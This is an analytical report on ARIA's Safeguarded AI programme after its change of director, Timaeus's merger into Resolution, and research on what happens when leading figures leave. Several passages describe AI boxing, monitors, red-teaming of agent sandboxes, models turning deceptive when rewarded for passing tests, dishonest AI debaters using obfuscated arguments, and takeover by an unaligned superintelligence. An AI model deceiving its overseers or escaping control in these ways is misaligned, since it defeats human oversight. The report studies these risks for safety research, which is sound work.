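Davidad also changed his mind about international governance. He spoke in favour of it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but in the January 2026 dialogue with Vals he saw little hope of it. Political interest in AI safety and in cooperation among democracies had declined, models that anyone can download kept improving, and China was making progress towards its own supply of advanced chips. In July he pointed to a Reuters report on a Chinese project to end dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print such chips. He argued that even if the project fails, China's leaders now have enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down.

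In the first thesis, he had expected rival developers to accept safeguards once they could check one another's certificates. Certificates can work when every party prefers shared restraint to a race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But in July he told The Cognitive Revolution that some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down. Certificates cannot resolve this situation, which game theorists call deadlock, because these parties would refuse shared restraint even if they fully trusted one another.

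He thinks they would change their minds if everyone knew the risk was very high, but that the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. The apparent progress on alignment that makes him hopeful is therefore also part of why he has given up on an agreement. He still thinks a narrower agreement is possible, in which the United States and China restrict their strongest models to vetted organizations to prevent misuse but remain free to compete.

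Time had also run short. When he proposed OAA in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, which others thought wildly optimistic. He still holds to that estimate, which would mean some time between 2027 and 2032. In July he said the method "would need to have been ready now" to serve as the way to avoid a dangerous superintelligence.

He still believes people could keep a superintelligence in a secure container and give it only problems with exactly one right answer. To have it design a face mask, they would specify the cost, weight and efficiency, then add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as surface smoothness, until only one design qualified. The AI could then only supply that design or refuse, so it could hide nothing in it. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

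### Alignment with Awakening

Davidad announced his next agenda, "Alignment with Awakening", on 1 April 2026, around the time he left the director's post. A correction to Center for Humane Technology's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself* (2026), a podcast episode he recorded while still at ARIA, describes it as "his own alignment initiative". He wants to train AI systems to be wise, by which he means good at judging which moral claims are true. He believes that the world's contemplative and religious traditions have made real progress on this over thousands of years and broadly agree at their deepest level, so developers could give their best texts more weight in training. He would also have models grade their own work in light of the traditions' principles, instead of using automatic tests and quick human ratings.

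The new agenda aims at an AI that deserves trust, which is almost the reverse of OAA, which was meant to make trust in the AI unnecessary. Davidad connects the two agendas through what he calls a coalition of aligned AIs. He expects rogue AI systems to exist, but also many good ones, which could cooperate to defend against the rogue ones if they could prove things to one another. Safeguarded AI's tools would make such proofs possible. He conceded to Labenz that he had no firm account of how the coalition would begin, and said that new forms of cooperation usually start by chance, when many people are trying different things.

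The new agenda is also in some tension with one of his hopes for the old one. In November 2025 he wanted AI companies to train their models on ARIA's tools. By July he was warning that rewarding models for passing tests makes them deceptive. He could consistently defend both positions, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test, and his priorities in January included training methods that combine hard checks with wiser judgement. But a company that followed his new advice would have less use for the tools in training than he had suggested to ARIA.

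### The two theses compared

Ammann published the second thesis in May 2026, within weeks of taking over. In it, ARIA says that since the first thesis, AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would now work on making society more resilient. The reduced chance of agreement is davidad's own reason, which ARIA has now officially adopted.

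| | First thesis (v1, early 2024) | Second thesis (v2, May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that AI with mathematical guarantees can do valuable work, and so build agreement to use powerful AI only in this way | Verify software and other systems as fast as AI agents produce them, and so make society more resilient |
| Gatekeeper | The central component | Absent from the plan, though some of its parts remain |
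| Technical areas | Tooling, machine learning and applications | Tooling and applications |
| First applications | Physical systems and operations, such as energy networks and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| End date | Four years from the 2024 launch, with later plans running to the end of 2027 | End of 2027 |

Ammann starts from a practical problem that hardly existed in 2024: AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. As evidence, she cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs by itself, a task the testers estimated would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

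She uses the word "gatekeeper" only to describe the earlier plan, but she keeps some of its technical ideas. Like davidad, she wants specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. She also mentions systems in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup can take over, with a certificate covering the whole arrangement. In the first thesis, such systems were to stand between powerful AI and the world, whereas now they are one type of product that the tools might help people build.

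ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the machine-learning nonprofit to tooling. Ammann kept tooling's four existing lines of work: the shared mathematical theory, the proof database, the interface between people and AI, and the social questions of who decides what is safe enough. She also kept the comparison with Codd's database paper. The main change is that Ammann expects the primary users to be AI agents, while people concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions.

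In July, Davidad said that the theorists' joint document would run to hundreds of pages and that he expected the first useful tools at the end of 2027, as originally planned. The document was still outstanding in late September. The database is now called Kolm, and an early version is on GitHub. Its developers plan to let it exchange proofs with Lean, an established program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Davidad wants Kolm to suit "a million geniuses in a data center" because he expects most future gains to come from large numbers of AIs cooperating.

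### Eight cybersecurity projects

The largest new commitment since the handover is in cybersecurity. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20 million to teams to test how far AI-assisted formal proof can now go. It published the call for proposals on 20 May and later committed £22 million to eight projects. That is 37% of the programme's budget, more than davidad had planned to give the nonprofit. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

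ARIA calls the teams that build these systems blue teams. Suppose one of them wants to stop an AI agent from reading files outside its own folder. The team first writes a threat model, which might assume that an attacker controls everything the agent reads but cannot alter the computer's processor. It then states the security property in a formal language and uses AI to help write the program and a proof that no sequence of inputs can break the property. A small, trusted program checks the proof. A separate red team attacks the finished system, looking especially for ways around the assumptions. ARIA has the blue teams work in eight-week cycles so they can raise or lower their ambitions as AI improves.

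The new projects have the same parts as the original design. The threat model and the rules of the programming language serve as the world model, the security property is the safety specification, and the machine-checked proof is the certificate. Software is a much easier problem than a power grid because people wrote its rules and can state them exactly. Critics of OAA doubted that anyone could describe the physical world accurately enough for a proof about it to mean much. The new projects largely avoid that difficulty, so their success would be little evidence that the original plan could have worked.

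The new projects have a good precedent in the American HACMS programme, which Fisher had started at DARPA. HACMS used formally verified components, including the core of an operating system. Professional attackers failed to break these components in sustained tests on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. But the work of verifying a program has historically grown very quickly with its size. Ammann is betting that AI has changed this. She plans to move on to hardware, then to physical systems such as energy and transport, as the tools improve.

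### What survived

On one reading, Safeguarded AI is a clear case of work that survived its originator. Tooling teams kept their contracts, money and objectives, and the theorists are still writing the document davidad asked for. The new director already understood the programme when she took over, and it has eight new projects. ARIA's older page introducing the team quotes davidad as wanting to use general-purpose AI to "construct guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems for high-risk contexts". That would describe the programme today if "AI systems" were replaced with "software".

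On the other reading, the programme kept its name and tools but lost its original safety argument. ARIA no longer expects a successful demonstration to persuade developers and governments in time, and that persuasion was the step that was supposed to prevent a catastrophe. ARIA said in its handover announcement that the core mission was unchanged, but it described that mission as "building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI", whereas in 2024 the toolkit had been a means to the mission.

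The programme has kept most of its engineering goals but given up the political goal they were supposed to serve, an agreement between rival developers. If all eight cybersecurity teams produce verified software that millions of people use, the new plan will have succeeded. Under the 2024 plan, that would have been only a partial success, because it would have shown that the tools worked but not that a certified AI could run anything valuable, and it would have brought rival developers no closer to an agreement. Most of what counted as success under the old plan would still count now, since balancing an electricity grid is still among the applications Ammann hopes to reach.

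The first reading describes the research accurately, but the second describes the agenda better because the agenda is now meant to reach safe AI by a different route. ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" funding area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

One argument for the new route is that even partial success is worth having. A verified operating system protects the people who use it whatever anyone else does, whereas under the old plan a single powerful developer who refused to use a gatekeeper could have undone much of the benefit. Davidad said in July that attacks by rogue AI would for now come largely through computer systems, and that software, unusually, is something people can fully defend. The weakness is that verified software does nothing about other kinds of attack. For biological attacks, he suggests verifying that an automated factory can make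 only masks and similar protective goods, but ARIA is funding nothing close to that.

### Whose change was it?

The programme's new direction began with davidad, when he gave up the machine-learning award and proposed a verified firewall, so it cannot be attributed to the change of director. In the dialogue with Vals the following January, he said he was steering his ARIA programme towards tools that current models could already use, and that would in time let a "massive fleet of agents" build verified hardware and software together. Ammann's statement of the programme's ambition four months later is very similar.

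Davidad's change of mind and his departure were separate tests of how much the programme depended on him. Its aim changed within months of his change of mind, as one would expect if it depended on him heavily. After he left, it stayed on the course he had just set. If he had left in early 2025, while he still believed in gatekeepers, we would know more about whether a successor could continue his original agenda, or would want to.

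Ammann may also have shaped the plan before she inherited it. While she was technical specialist, she discussed resilience, computer systems that favour the defender, and coalitions of humans and AI on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. All three ideas now appear in statements by davidad or ARIA. She was also among the first people he told of his doubts about the machine-learning award. The two worked closely together and probably influenced each other. The speed of AI progress might also have led any director to a similar conclusion.

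Her thesis does depart from his views on one important point, alignment. Davidad thinks today's models are probably on course to be good, while Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should even assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". She wants to use AI without having to trust it blindly, so her plan would still make sense if he turned out to be wrong.

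They may also differ about human control. Ammann wants a small human team to be able to direct and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents, and worries that people might lose their means of keeping institutions in check. Davidad told Vals that keeping the long-run future under recognizably human control was an "anti-goal" for him. They could both be right, since she is writing about the next few years and he was talking about the distant future. Still, the difference suggests that the programme did not simply follow its originator into his new agenda.

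### Depending on Ammann

Ammann has the same formal powers that davidad had, but fewer decisions left to make. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tooling, and it has since committed much of the remaining applications money to the cybersecurity awards. She can still choose further projects from the open call, decide whether to hold another one in 2027, and change what counts as an ambitious goal, which she says she will do regularly. If she left next year, most of the funded work would continue until its contracts ended.

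If Ammann left, the hardest part of her work to replace would be bringing the programme's pieces together. Only she and davidad have followed the whole programme since the research began, and he now has another agenda. Martínez Suñé, the science and technology lead, might be able to replace her. ARIA gave Ammann the same title when it described her work under davidad. If he now works as closely with Ammann as she did with davidad, ARIA has repeated the arrangement that made the first handover possible. That arrangement depends more on two people working together for a long time than on the term limit.

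Ammann is also the natural person to defend the programme's purpose, and the programme probably now depends on her for this rather than on davidad. Her MATS profile describes her field as "AI assurance and civilisational resilience", which closely matches the second thesis. She and davidad have already rewritten the purpose, and a successor with other interests could do so again. There is little time for that, though, because the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027 and a typical three-year appointment would keep her in the post until 2029.

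### After 2027

Ammann writes that if the programme succeeds, other people will build its most important applications after it ends. Work on the tools is open-source or under similarly permissive terms by default, so anyone can continue it without ARIA's permission. The cybersecurity teams may keep some of their work private and sell it, and ARIA chose them partly for their ability to get it widely used.

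The verified software has the better chance of lasting. If a team's code is adopted by an established project such as Android, the project will already have engineers to maintain the code and users who would notice if it broke. The engineers would also have to keep the proofs up to date, since a change to the program can invalidate a proof about it. Ammann counts proofs that survive such changes among her harder goals for the teams.

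The tools have had no prospect of such a home since ARIA cancelled the nonprofit. In May 2026 Ammann listed their maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the questions she was still trying to answer. People who rescue abandoned open-source projects are often users who need the software, but davidad forecast that the first useful tools would arrive just as the programme ends. If ARIA has not found a permanent owner by then, there may be few users to take the tools over.

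## Joining a larger organization: Timaeus and the founding of Resolution

In mid-2026 Timaeus merged into a much larger nonprofit whose chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving. Murfet kept his research agenda through the merger, whereas davidad left his at ARIA when he stepped down.

Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to AISI. In a farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he called AISI his favourite job so far and gave family reasons for leaving. He was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit and continue to advise AISI. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety work aside, because most of it seemed to need an AI company's models and computing power. He now considers that view a mistake, caused partly by groupthink, and thinks independent groups can try strategies the companies neglect.

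Resolution named seven founders at its launch. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, and Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. More researchers from both groups joined them. The main office is in Berkeley, California, and some staff work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

After dropping "Sequent", they chose the name "Resolution", which the organization explained has two technical meanings. One is a method of proof in logic. The other is the resolution of singularities, which describes a tangled shape in new coordinates that make it simple enough to analyse. Watanabe used this technique to calculate the learning coefficient, λ, so the new name still alludes to SLT.

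### What became of Timaeus

About two months after the launch, Resolution placed a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, a weekly discussion post on a widely read blog. According to the notice, Resolution had "merged with Timaeus", found an office and hired almost 30 people.

What happened to Timaeus as a legal entity is less clear. It started under a fiscal sponsor, but Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus* lists Timaeus Research as the recipient of its January 2025 grants. Simplify's *Resolution*, a job board entry for the new organization, reprints the grant announcement with "Timaeus Research Inc." in place of every "we" and adds that Resolution "renamed from Timaeus in October 2026". The founders may therefore have renamed Timaeus's corporation instead of setting up a new charity. The job board is weak evidence, though, because it also lists Resolution as launching in May with $160 million,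 a grant that Resolution announced only in July.

The research continued under both names. In July new models still appeared every few days on the Timaeus page on Hugging Face. Their labels suggest that researchers were training small Pythia models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In September Murfet and two colleagues published their work on reward models.

### Why the founders wanted something large

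At the start of 2025, Timaeus planned to focus on techniques that could improve the safety of "current and near-future frontier models". About a year and a half later, its leaders and their AISI colleagues wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. They thought this would be very hard for small groups to do in the two or three years that might remain before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

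They also argued that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". They said SLT might identify the knobs that control what a model learns, and the best time to turn them, without showing where to set them. In the reward-model experiment, for example, Murfet and his colleagues could make a model less sensitive to the style of an answer, but they needed a benchmark made by other people to know that it was too sensitive.

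Scalable oversight, the AISI group's main interest, might supply the settings. It uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which was right. The designers try to write the rules so that honesty is the best strategy, but the systems might never learn it in training. Predicting what training will produce is a problem for learning theory, so each group might provide something the other lacked.

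The founders expected such exchanges to happen much more often inside one organization. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have about six chances to build on one another's work.

The founders also wanted a larger organization because of automation. By late 2025, AI coding agents had become good enough to run experiments, and in 2026 an AI system settled a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The founders think theory makes automation safer, because a researcher can test an AI's idea by experiment and also check whether it follows from a proof. Doing this at scale requires engineers, a lot of computing power and access to the strongest models, which AI companies may refuse to outsiders with poor security.

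Access and security are the best arguments for a merger. A charity of about ten people can't afford a security team, but a larger one can spread the cost over all its research. Shared ideas are a weaker argument, because the AISI and Timaeus researchers had already found the connection between their subjects while working for separate organizations.

The founders wrote that they were not confident automation would work in time, even with AI systems that were not trying to deceive anyone. Irving had just co-written a paper called *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, and he explained the main problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Developers who make a mistake in improving an AI's abilities get a weak model, notice this and try again, but a superintelligence they have failed to align may take over before they can correct anything. An automated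 researcher could therefore become very good at improving whatever people can measure today and still miss an alignment error that could lead to a takeover.

### How theory might reach the AI companies

Resolution does not plan to train large models itself, so it can succeed only if AI companies use its results. Irving hopes to use simplified settings to show the companies which training methods would fail once models become more capable than their supervisors.

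Irving gave an example from his time at OpenAI, where he hired Beth Barnes to run debates between people. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them, but one remained. The dishonest debater could present an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and the honest debater could say only that there must be one. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving says nobody has a good solution.

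Current experiments with AI debaters may not reveal the problem, because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns. A theorist can instead model two very capable debaters mathematically and ask which rules would protect the honest one. If one set of rules failed and another worked, Resolution would publish both results and encourage companies to test the better rules on their own systems. Irving expects that the companies would still have to do much of the tuning.

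Irving says the companies do hardly any theory because decades of success have led them to trust experiments. That leaves plenty for Resolution to do, but it may also mean that few people inside the companies are ready to turn a theorem into a training method.

Resolution also wants to publish obstacles that it can't overcome. A convincing argument that a common method will fail could persuade companies to take more care, or governments to slow them down. The founders gave this as a reason for staying outside the companies, since it is "easier to be loud" from outside. Irving later said that he wanted to publish bad news throughout the work and not save it for a final warning. He pointed out that researchers in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, already honour such work. Some of the field's most famous results rule out whole families of proofs.

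### Several research areas under one chief scientist

In the interview, Irving listed six initial areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Research on personas examines how a model's traits are linked, since training that changes one can change many others. The launch post lists SLT under learning theory, along with other theories of deep learning and with computational mechanics, which studies how systems store information about their past.

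Each research director under Irving will run an area, with wide freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. The founders call this a federated structure and hope it will preserve the focus and strong leadership of small teams. Resolution had not fixed the areas, and wrote that the final portfolio "will depend on the research directors that join us".

This is a sensible way to attract good people, but it also makes each area depend on its director. If Resolution opens an area because it has found the right director, it may have little reason to keep the area when that director leaves. A successor would need to persuade Irving that the subject is still worth including.

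The interviewer, Tom Reed, asked whether Resolution might put everything into one approach if superintelligence seemed very close. Irving gave three reasons not to. Extra computing usually brings diminishing returns in any one area, so some of it is better used elsewhere. Even a week before somebody trains a superintelligence, people will probably still disagree about how close it is. And researchers need to know that they won't suddenly lose their jobs or resources because a colleague's project is going well.

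When asked which techniques would work in the end, Irving guessed a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight. Murfet's subject, learning dynamics, is therefore close to the centre of Irving's current thinking. But an organization could stay committed to learning theory and still lose interest in SLT. If Ji and colleagues' doubts about the singular part of the theory prove correct for other models, a reasonable director might keep some of Timaeus's methods and drop much of the theory behind them.

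Resolution is growing faster than its two-year target of 40 to 80 staff requires. A later advertisement, Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, describes an organization "scaling to 60+ staff in six months". The notice on Astral Codex Ten sought a chief operating officer to work beside Irving as a co-founder. The duties included helping to decide how to divide money among the research areas, so the directors are not free to set the size of their own budgets.

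### The $160 million

The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Resolution wrote that it went from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant of $160 million in six weeks. The grant is about a hundred times what the same funder had recommended for Timaeus in January 2025.

Because $52 million of the total depends partly on hiring, Resolution has a reason to hire quickly. If it reaches 60 staff at an average cost of $500,000 each per year, a plausible figure given the salaries it advertises, it would spend $30 million a year on staff. The $108 million in firm commitments would then last a little over three and a half years if Resolution spent nothing on computing. By comparison, Timaeus had about eight months of funding in February 2024.

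Resolution plans to look for other large donors once it can demonstrate that partly automated research works. It expects much more philanthropic money to become available from OpenAI's foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public. If the demonstration fails, Resolution will have to go back to Coefficient Giving with its main bet in doubt.

### What it has published

Irving's list of forum posts includes two research posts from after the launch, "Did you lie?" and "Thousand-dimensional structure". Neither title mentions SLT. "Did you lie?" evaluates lie detectors for AI models. It came out within two weeks of the launch, so most of the work must predate Resolution.

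The main SLT publication from the same period is the September paper on reward models. Hitchcock did the research for November's paper on susceptibilities in physics before joining Resolution. SLT therefore makes up a good part of the research Resolution's people have published since June. That is a poor guide to its future share, because projects finished in 2026 mostly reflect decisions made before the merger.

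Job advertisements may be a better guide to where the organization is heading. Timaeus had hired every new researcher to work on SLT. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist* lists learning theory alongside scalable oversight and complexity theory but does not mention SLT. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist (Philosophy)*, with a deadline at the end of September, is for a philosopher who can connect conceptual questions to experiments.

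### Where the dependence went

| | Timaeus before the merger | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Eight in early 2025 | Almost 30 about two months after launch |
| Coefficient Giving's share of funding | About 60% in 2025 | All of it at first |
| Research | SLT | Six areas, with SLT as part of one |
| Senior scientist | Murfet | Irving |

Before the merger, a single late grant could have caused Timaeus to collapse and forced its researchers to look for other jobs. That danger is now much smaller because Resolution can pay them for years. Resolution can also give them engineers and computing that Timaeus could not afford.

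In exchange, SLT has lost its guaranteed place. Timaeus existed to pursue SLT and could hardly have dropped it without becoming a different organization. Resolution could scale SLT back in an ordinary budget decision while its other work continued. Irving said in an interview that he would not take all of an area's resources away, but an informal promise like that depends on the person who made it.

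Irving's position could also be good for the agenda. He made his reputation in scalable oversight, not SLT, so he has less reason than Murfet to believe in SLT. Timaeus never had a senior scientist above Murfet who could tell him that a line of research was not worth another year. But Irving may not be a good judge of this research, since he has five other areas to follow and the mathematics is specialized.

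Murfet remains hard to replace because none of the changes gave anyone else his knowledge of the theory, and automation could make his judgement matter more. The founders compare their plan to a university that rewards a successful young professor with a larger laboratory, so that one person's good taste in problems guides more research. At Resolution, AI systems would do much of the additional work. If a director chose problems badly, many more experiments would go in the wrong direction.

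The founders also hope to record how experts choose problems and definitions, so that AI models can learn to do it. Success would reduce dependence on people like Murfet more than any textbook or deputy could. But the founders wrote in June that it was unclear how to transfer this ability deliberately.

Irving thinks researchers tend to overestimate how much an agenda depends on them. In the interview, he said that some people stay at AI companies because they believe nobody else would pursue their work, but that their employers would probably "pick up the slack" if they left. That is plausible at a company with many safety researchers, but less so for SLT, because most of the people who know how to apply it to alignment now work for Resolution.

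If Resolution gave up on SLT, mathematicians elsewhere would still work on the theory. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) works out the coefficients for statistical models of how people answer test questions, a subject with no connection to alignment. Outsiders such as Ji and colleagues could also continue to test the methods on language models, but they would have no organization like Timaeus to join.

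Resolution as a whole also depends on Irving. He supervises the directors, and the founders cited his and Murfet's reputations as a reason to expect they could recruit leading theorists. If he left, a chief operating officer could take over much of the management, but probably not his scientific role.

### The people it hired

AISI lost Irving, its chief scientist, and at least two other members of its alignment team. The team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme to bring more researchers into the field. Irving would have moved to California for his family anyway, but the others might have stayed if he had not started Resolution.

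They will be difficult to replace. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, and in his farewell post he invited experienced people to apply for his job. A nonprofit also can't match AISI's influence with other governments. Irving recalled that those governments paid more attention to evidence from independent groups when AISI presented it together with its own. His continuing advisory role makes up for only part of the loss.

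The founders raised a similar worry about smaller alignment groups. Donors have money but too few experienced researchers to fund, and Resolution wants to hire the same people who might otherwise start or lead such groups. The five-person agent foundations team that joined in 2026 shows how quickly one employer can gather much of a small field.

Resolution may draw good people away from groups that still pay what Timaeus did. In early 2025 Timaeus offered between $70,000 and $140,000 for jobs ranging from engineer to research lead. At Resolution, the lowest grade of engineer earns $141,000 working remotely or $236,000 in person, and the highest earns $930,000 in person, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*.

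Researchers at the start of their careers may gain least. The founders wrote that they did not currently plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring, and might unintentionally reduce this group's opportunities. They considered this a real loss, since fields stay productive when older and younger scientists work together. The loss could be especially serious for SLT, because Timaeus had brought in newcomers through short contracts, conferences and mentoring, and anyone who eventually replaces Murfet will probably need years of that kind of training.

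Resolution has offered several remedies. It intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could also help people do harm. It hopes to share its automation software with other groups, although AI companies' security rules may prevent this. It also promised to speak up to donors on behalf of smaller organizations. In June it said it might explore regranting, or passing some of its money on to others. By July the firm part of its grant included a small budget for this.

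Open publication will help groups that already have the staff to use the results, but it will not replace a colleague who has left for a higher salary. Regranting could help more, depending on how small the budget is. It would also put Resolution in the awkward position of choosing which groups to fund while trying to hire their best researchers.

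## What happens elsewhere when a leading figure leaves

Davidad still advises Safeguarded AI and Murfet still leads the work on SLT, so neither agenda has yet had to continue without its originator. Economists have studied what happens when eminent scientists and company founders are gone entirely, and for decades American research agencies have replaced their programme managers every few years. There are also cases in alignment, including the Alignment Research Center, whose founder left for a government job and later came back.

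### Why economists study sudden deaths

Leaders often leave a project because it is going badly. If it then declines, the cause may be their departure or the problems that made them leave. Others wait until the work is in good hands, so the project does well afterwards and they look less important than they were. An unexpected death is unrelated to how the work was going, so economists can compare the people left behind with similar people who lost nobody, and treat the difference as the dead person's contribution.

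Davidad's departure was very different because he had already changed the programme's direction and had a deputy who knew the work. People may blame his departure if Safeguarded AI disappoints, even for problems he had noticed before he left. They may also conclude that he was always replaceable if the programme does well, although he handed over at an unusually convenient time.

The bias mostly makes Timaeus's agenda look more durable than it is, because Timaeus's leaders moved to a larger and much richer organization. If research on SLT flourishes at Resolution, the money may be the reason, and Murfet will have been there throughout. There is also a weaker bias in the other direction, because the founders had already concluded that SLT could not provide the full picture. If Resolution scales the research back, those doubts may be the cause rather than the merger.

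The death of a leading figure is harder on an organization than most departures, because colleagues can no longer ask that person for advice. Departures can be worse in another way, because someone who leaves may announce that they no longer believe in the plan or hire their old colleagues to work on a different one.

### Star scientists and their coauthors

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After the deaths, their coauthors published 5% to 8% less on average, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted.

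MIT News described an earlier draft, which followed 8,220 coauthors and found that their output fell by 5% to 10% on average. The decline was larger for coauthors whose subjects overlapped more with the star's. This suggests that coauthors lost the star's ideas as well as the benefit of a famous name on their papers.

The decline also began only several years after the death, and collaborations already under way did not suffer, according to a UC San Diego press release. If the same holds for research agendas, the steady work of ARIA's theorists since the change of director is weak evidence that they can do without davidad. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which may be before any decline would appear.

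Most of ARIA's theorists have their own lines of research, like these coauthors, so a 5% to 8% loss is a reasonable guess for their output, though not for their progress on the common language. The figure is probably too low for the researchers who came from Timaeus, because their subject overlaps almost completely with Murfet's.

### Who moves in afterwards

A larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died prematurely, separating articles by each star's collaborators from articles by everyone else. After a star's death, the collaborators' contributions fell steeply. In the working-paper version, articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6% on average.

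The additional articles were more likely than usual to become highly cited, and many came from scientists who had not previously worked in the star's field. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all discouraged outsiders, who entered only fields that were less hostile to outside ideas. They concluded that stars tend to keep their leading positions "a bit too long".

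A star researcher's death can therefore set back their agenda while helping the wider subject, because their closest collaborators produce less and other researchers enter with different questions.

There is little sign that anyone is waiting for Murfet to leave before entering the field or criticizing it. Timaeus has taught SLT to newcomers from the start, and critics such as Skalse, and Ji and colleagues, published their objections while he was active. Resources are the barrier most likely to matter for SLT, since Resolution employs most of the people who apply the theory to alignment.

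At Safeguarded AI, newcomers did not have to wait for davidad to leave, because he had proposed the turn to cybersecurity himself. The cybersecurity projects funded under Ammann still look like the pattern in the life sciences, in that new people are working on new questions in a field that a leading figure has just left.

### Firms that lose their founder

The evidence on startups has changed direction. In *Dead Founders*, the management scholar Lasse Lien (2008) summarized a paper by the economist Hans Hvide as finding that a founder's death did almost unnoticeable damage to a new firm on all the usual measures of performance. Lien inferred that founders matter because they discover an opportunity and get a firm started, and that other people can run the firm just as well.

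Hvide later reached a very different result with Sascha Becker. In an earlier version of their study, they paired each of 341 firms whose founder had died with a similar firm started in the same year, then compared how the two firms' performance had changed. The University of Warwick's *Do entrepreneurs matter* gives the results for founders who owned most of their firm. Two years after the death, these firms' survival rate was 20% lower than that of the comparison group. Over four years, firms lost 60% of their sales and 17% of their jobs on average. Becker and Hvide had expected a dip and then a recovery, but they saw no general rebound even after four years.

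The final version uses a much larger sample. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, it draws on tax records for 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015. Becker and Hvide counted anyone who held at least 10% of a firm at the start as an entrepreneur, and found 1,500 deaths among them. Small firms were more likely to close. Larger ones tended to survive but grew less. The average effect on sales was about 60%.

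Becker and Hvide's *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* tested whether firms suffer simply from having to change managers in a hurry, by comparing the deaths of managers who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who had not. Losing a founder did more harm, so they attribute the effect to something special about the founder rather than to the disruption. By analogy, Safeguarded AI would have suffered more from losing davidad in 2024 than it would from losing Ammann now, even though both have held the same office.

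*Founding teams and startup performance* (2021), a separate study of premature deaths, also reports large and persistent losses in size, survival and productivity. The losses were greater in firms with small founding teams. The death of an early employee also did measurable harm, though less than the death of a founder. Having seven founders should give Resolution some protection, although only one of them originated the work on SLT. The result for early employees suggests that losing people such as Wang, who have led much of the newer research but are not founders, could also do harm.

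The Norwegian figures also suggest that headcount is a poor measure of how well an organization is doing. Firms that had lost more than half of their sales had kept most of their staff. A research group could keep employing people for years after it ran out of good ideas, especially if it had a large grant.

### Programme managers on fixed terms

ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, appoints its programme directors for three years and funds projects that usually last two or three. Most projects therefore start under one director and finish under another. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined whether these changes of director harmed projects, using data on 234 that had finished by the end of 2015.

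Seventy per cent of the projects had changed director at least once. After controlling for the type of organization, the size of the award and the planned length of the project, the committee's consultants found no significant relationship between a change of director and whether a project ended early, met all its milestones or finished without meeting important ones. Projects that had changed director were more likely to file a patent application.

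These results are encouraging, with two reservations. ARPA-E's directors grade the projects they run and can also change the milestones, which happened in at least 45% of projects, so a new director could keep a project's grade up by adjusting its goals. The result on patents may reflect how long projects ran. Directors extended projects by half a year on average, and a longer project has more time both to change director and to file for a patent. The consultants adjusted only for the length planned at the start.

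ARPA-E makes handovers easier in ways that ARIA partly shares. It sets aside the money for a whole project in the first year, and outside contractors with technical knowledge stay on when a director leaves. Its directors have the most influence before a project begins, when they choose what to fund. If the agency had funded only the proposals with the best reviews, 49% of its projects would not have been funded. So a director's departure can leave current projects unharmed but still change which projects exist a few years later.

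DARPA's experience is less reassuring. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson, 2001) concluded that the rapid turnover of managers makes it harder to get the agency's work into military use. New managers often cared less about inherited programmes because they could not claim to have started them. Companies in one large DARPA project complained about this repeatedly, and one described a successor as "more interested in his start-up program" than in getting the older work adopted.

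One of their cases is SPEAKeasy, a military radio that could switch between many types of signal by changing its software. It did very well in a field exercise in 1996, but six months later a new DARPA director ended the research and withdrew its last thirty months of funding. The army and the air force were reluctant to take it over. The programme's manager then happened to mention it to an official from the defence secretary's office at a retirement ceremony, and the official set up a group to look into it. By late 1997 the Pentagon had adopted a plan for a common radio system based largely on SPEAKeasy. The navy, which had not paid for any of the work, was the first service to use the technology.

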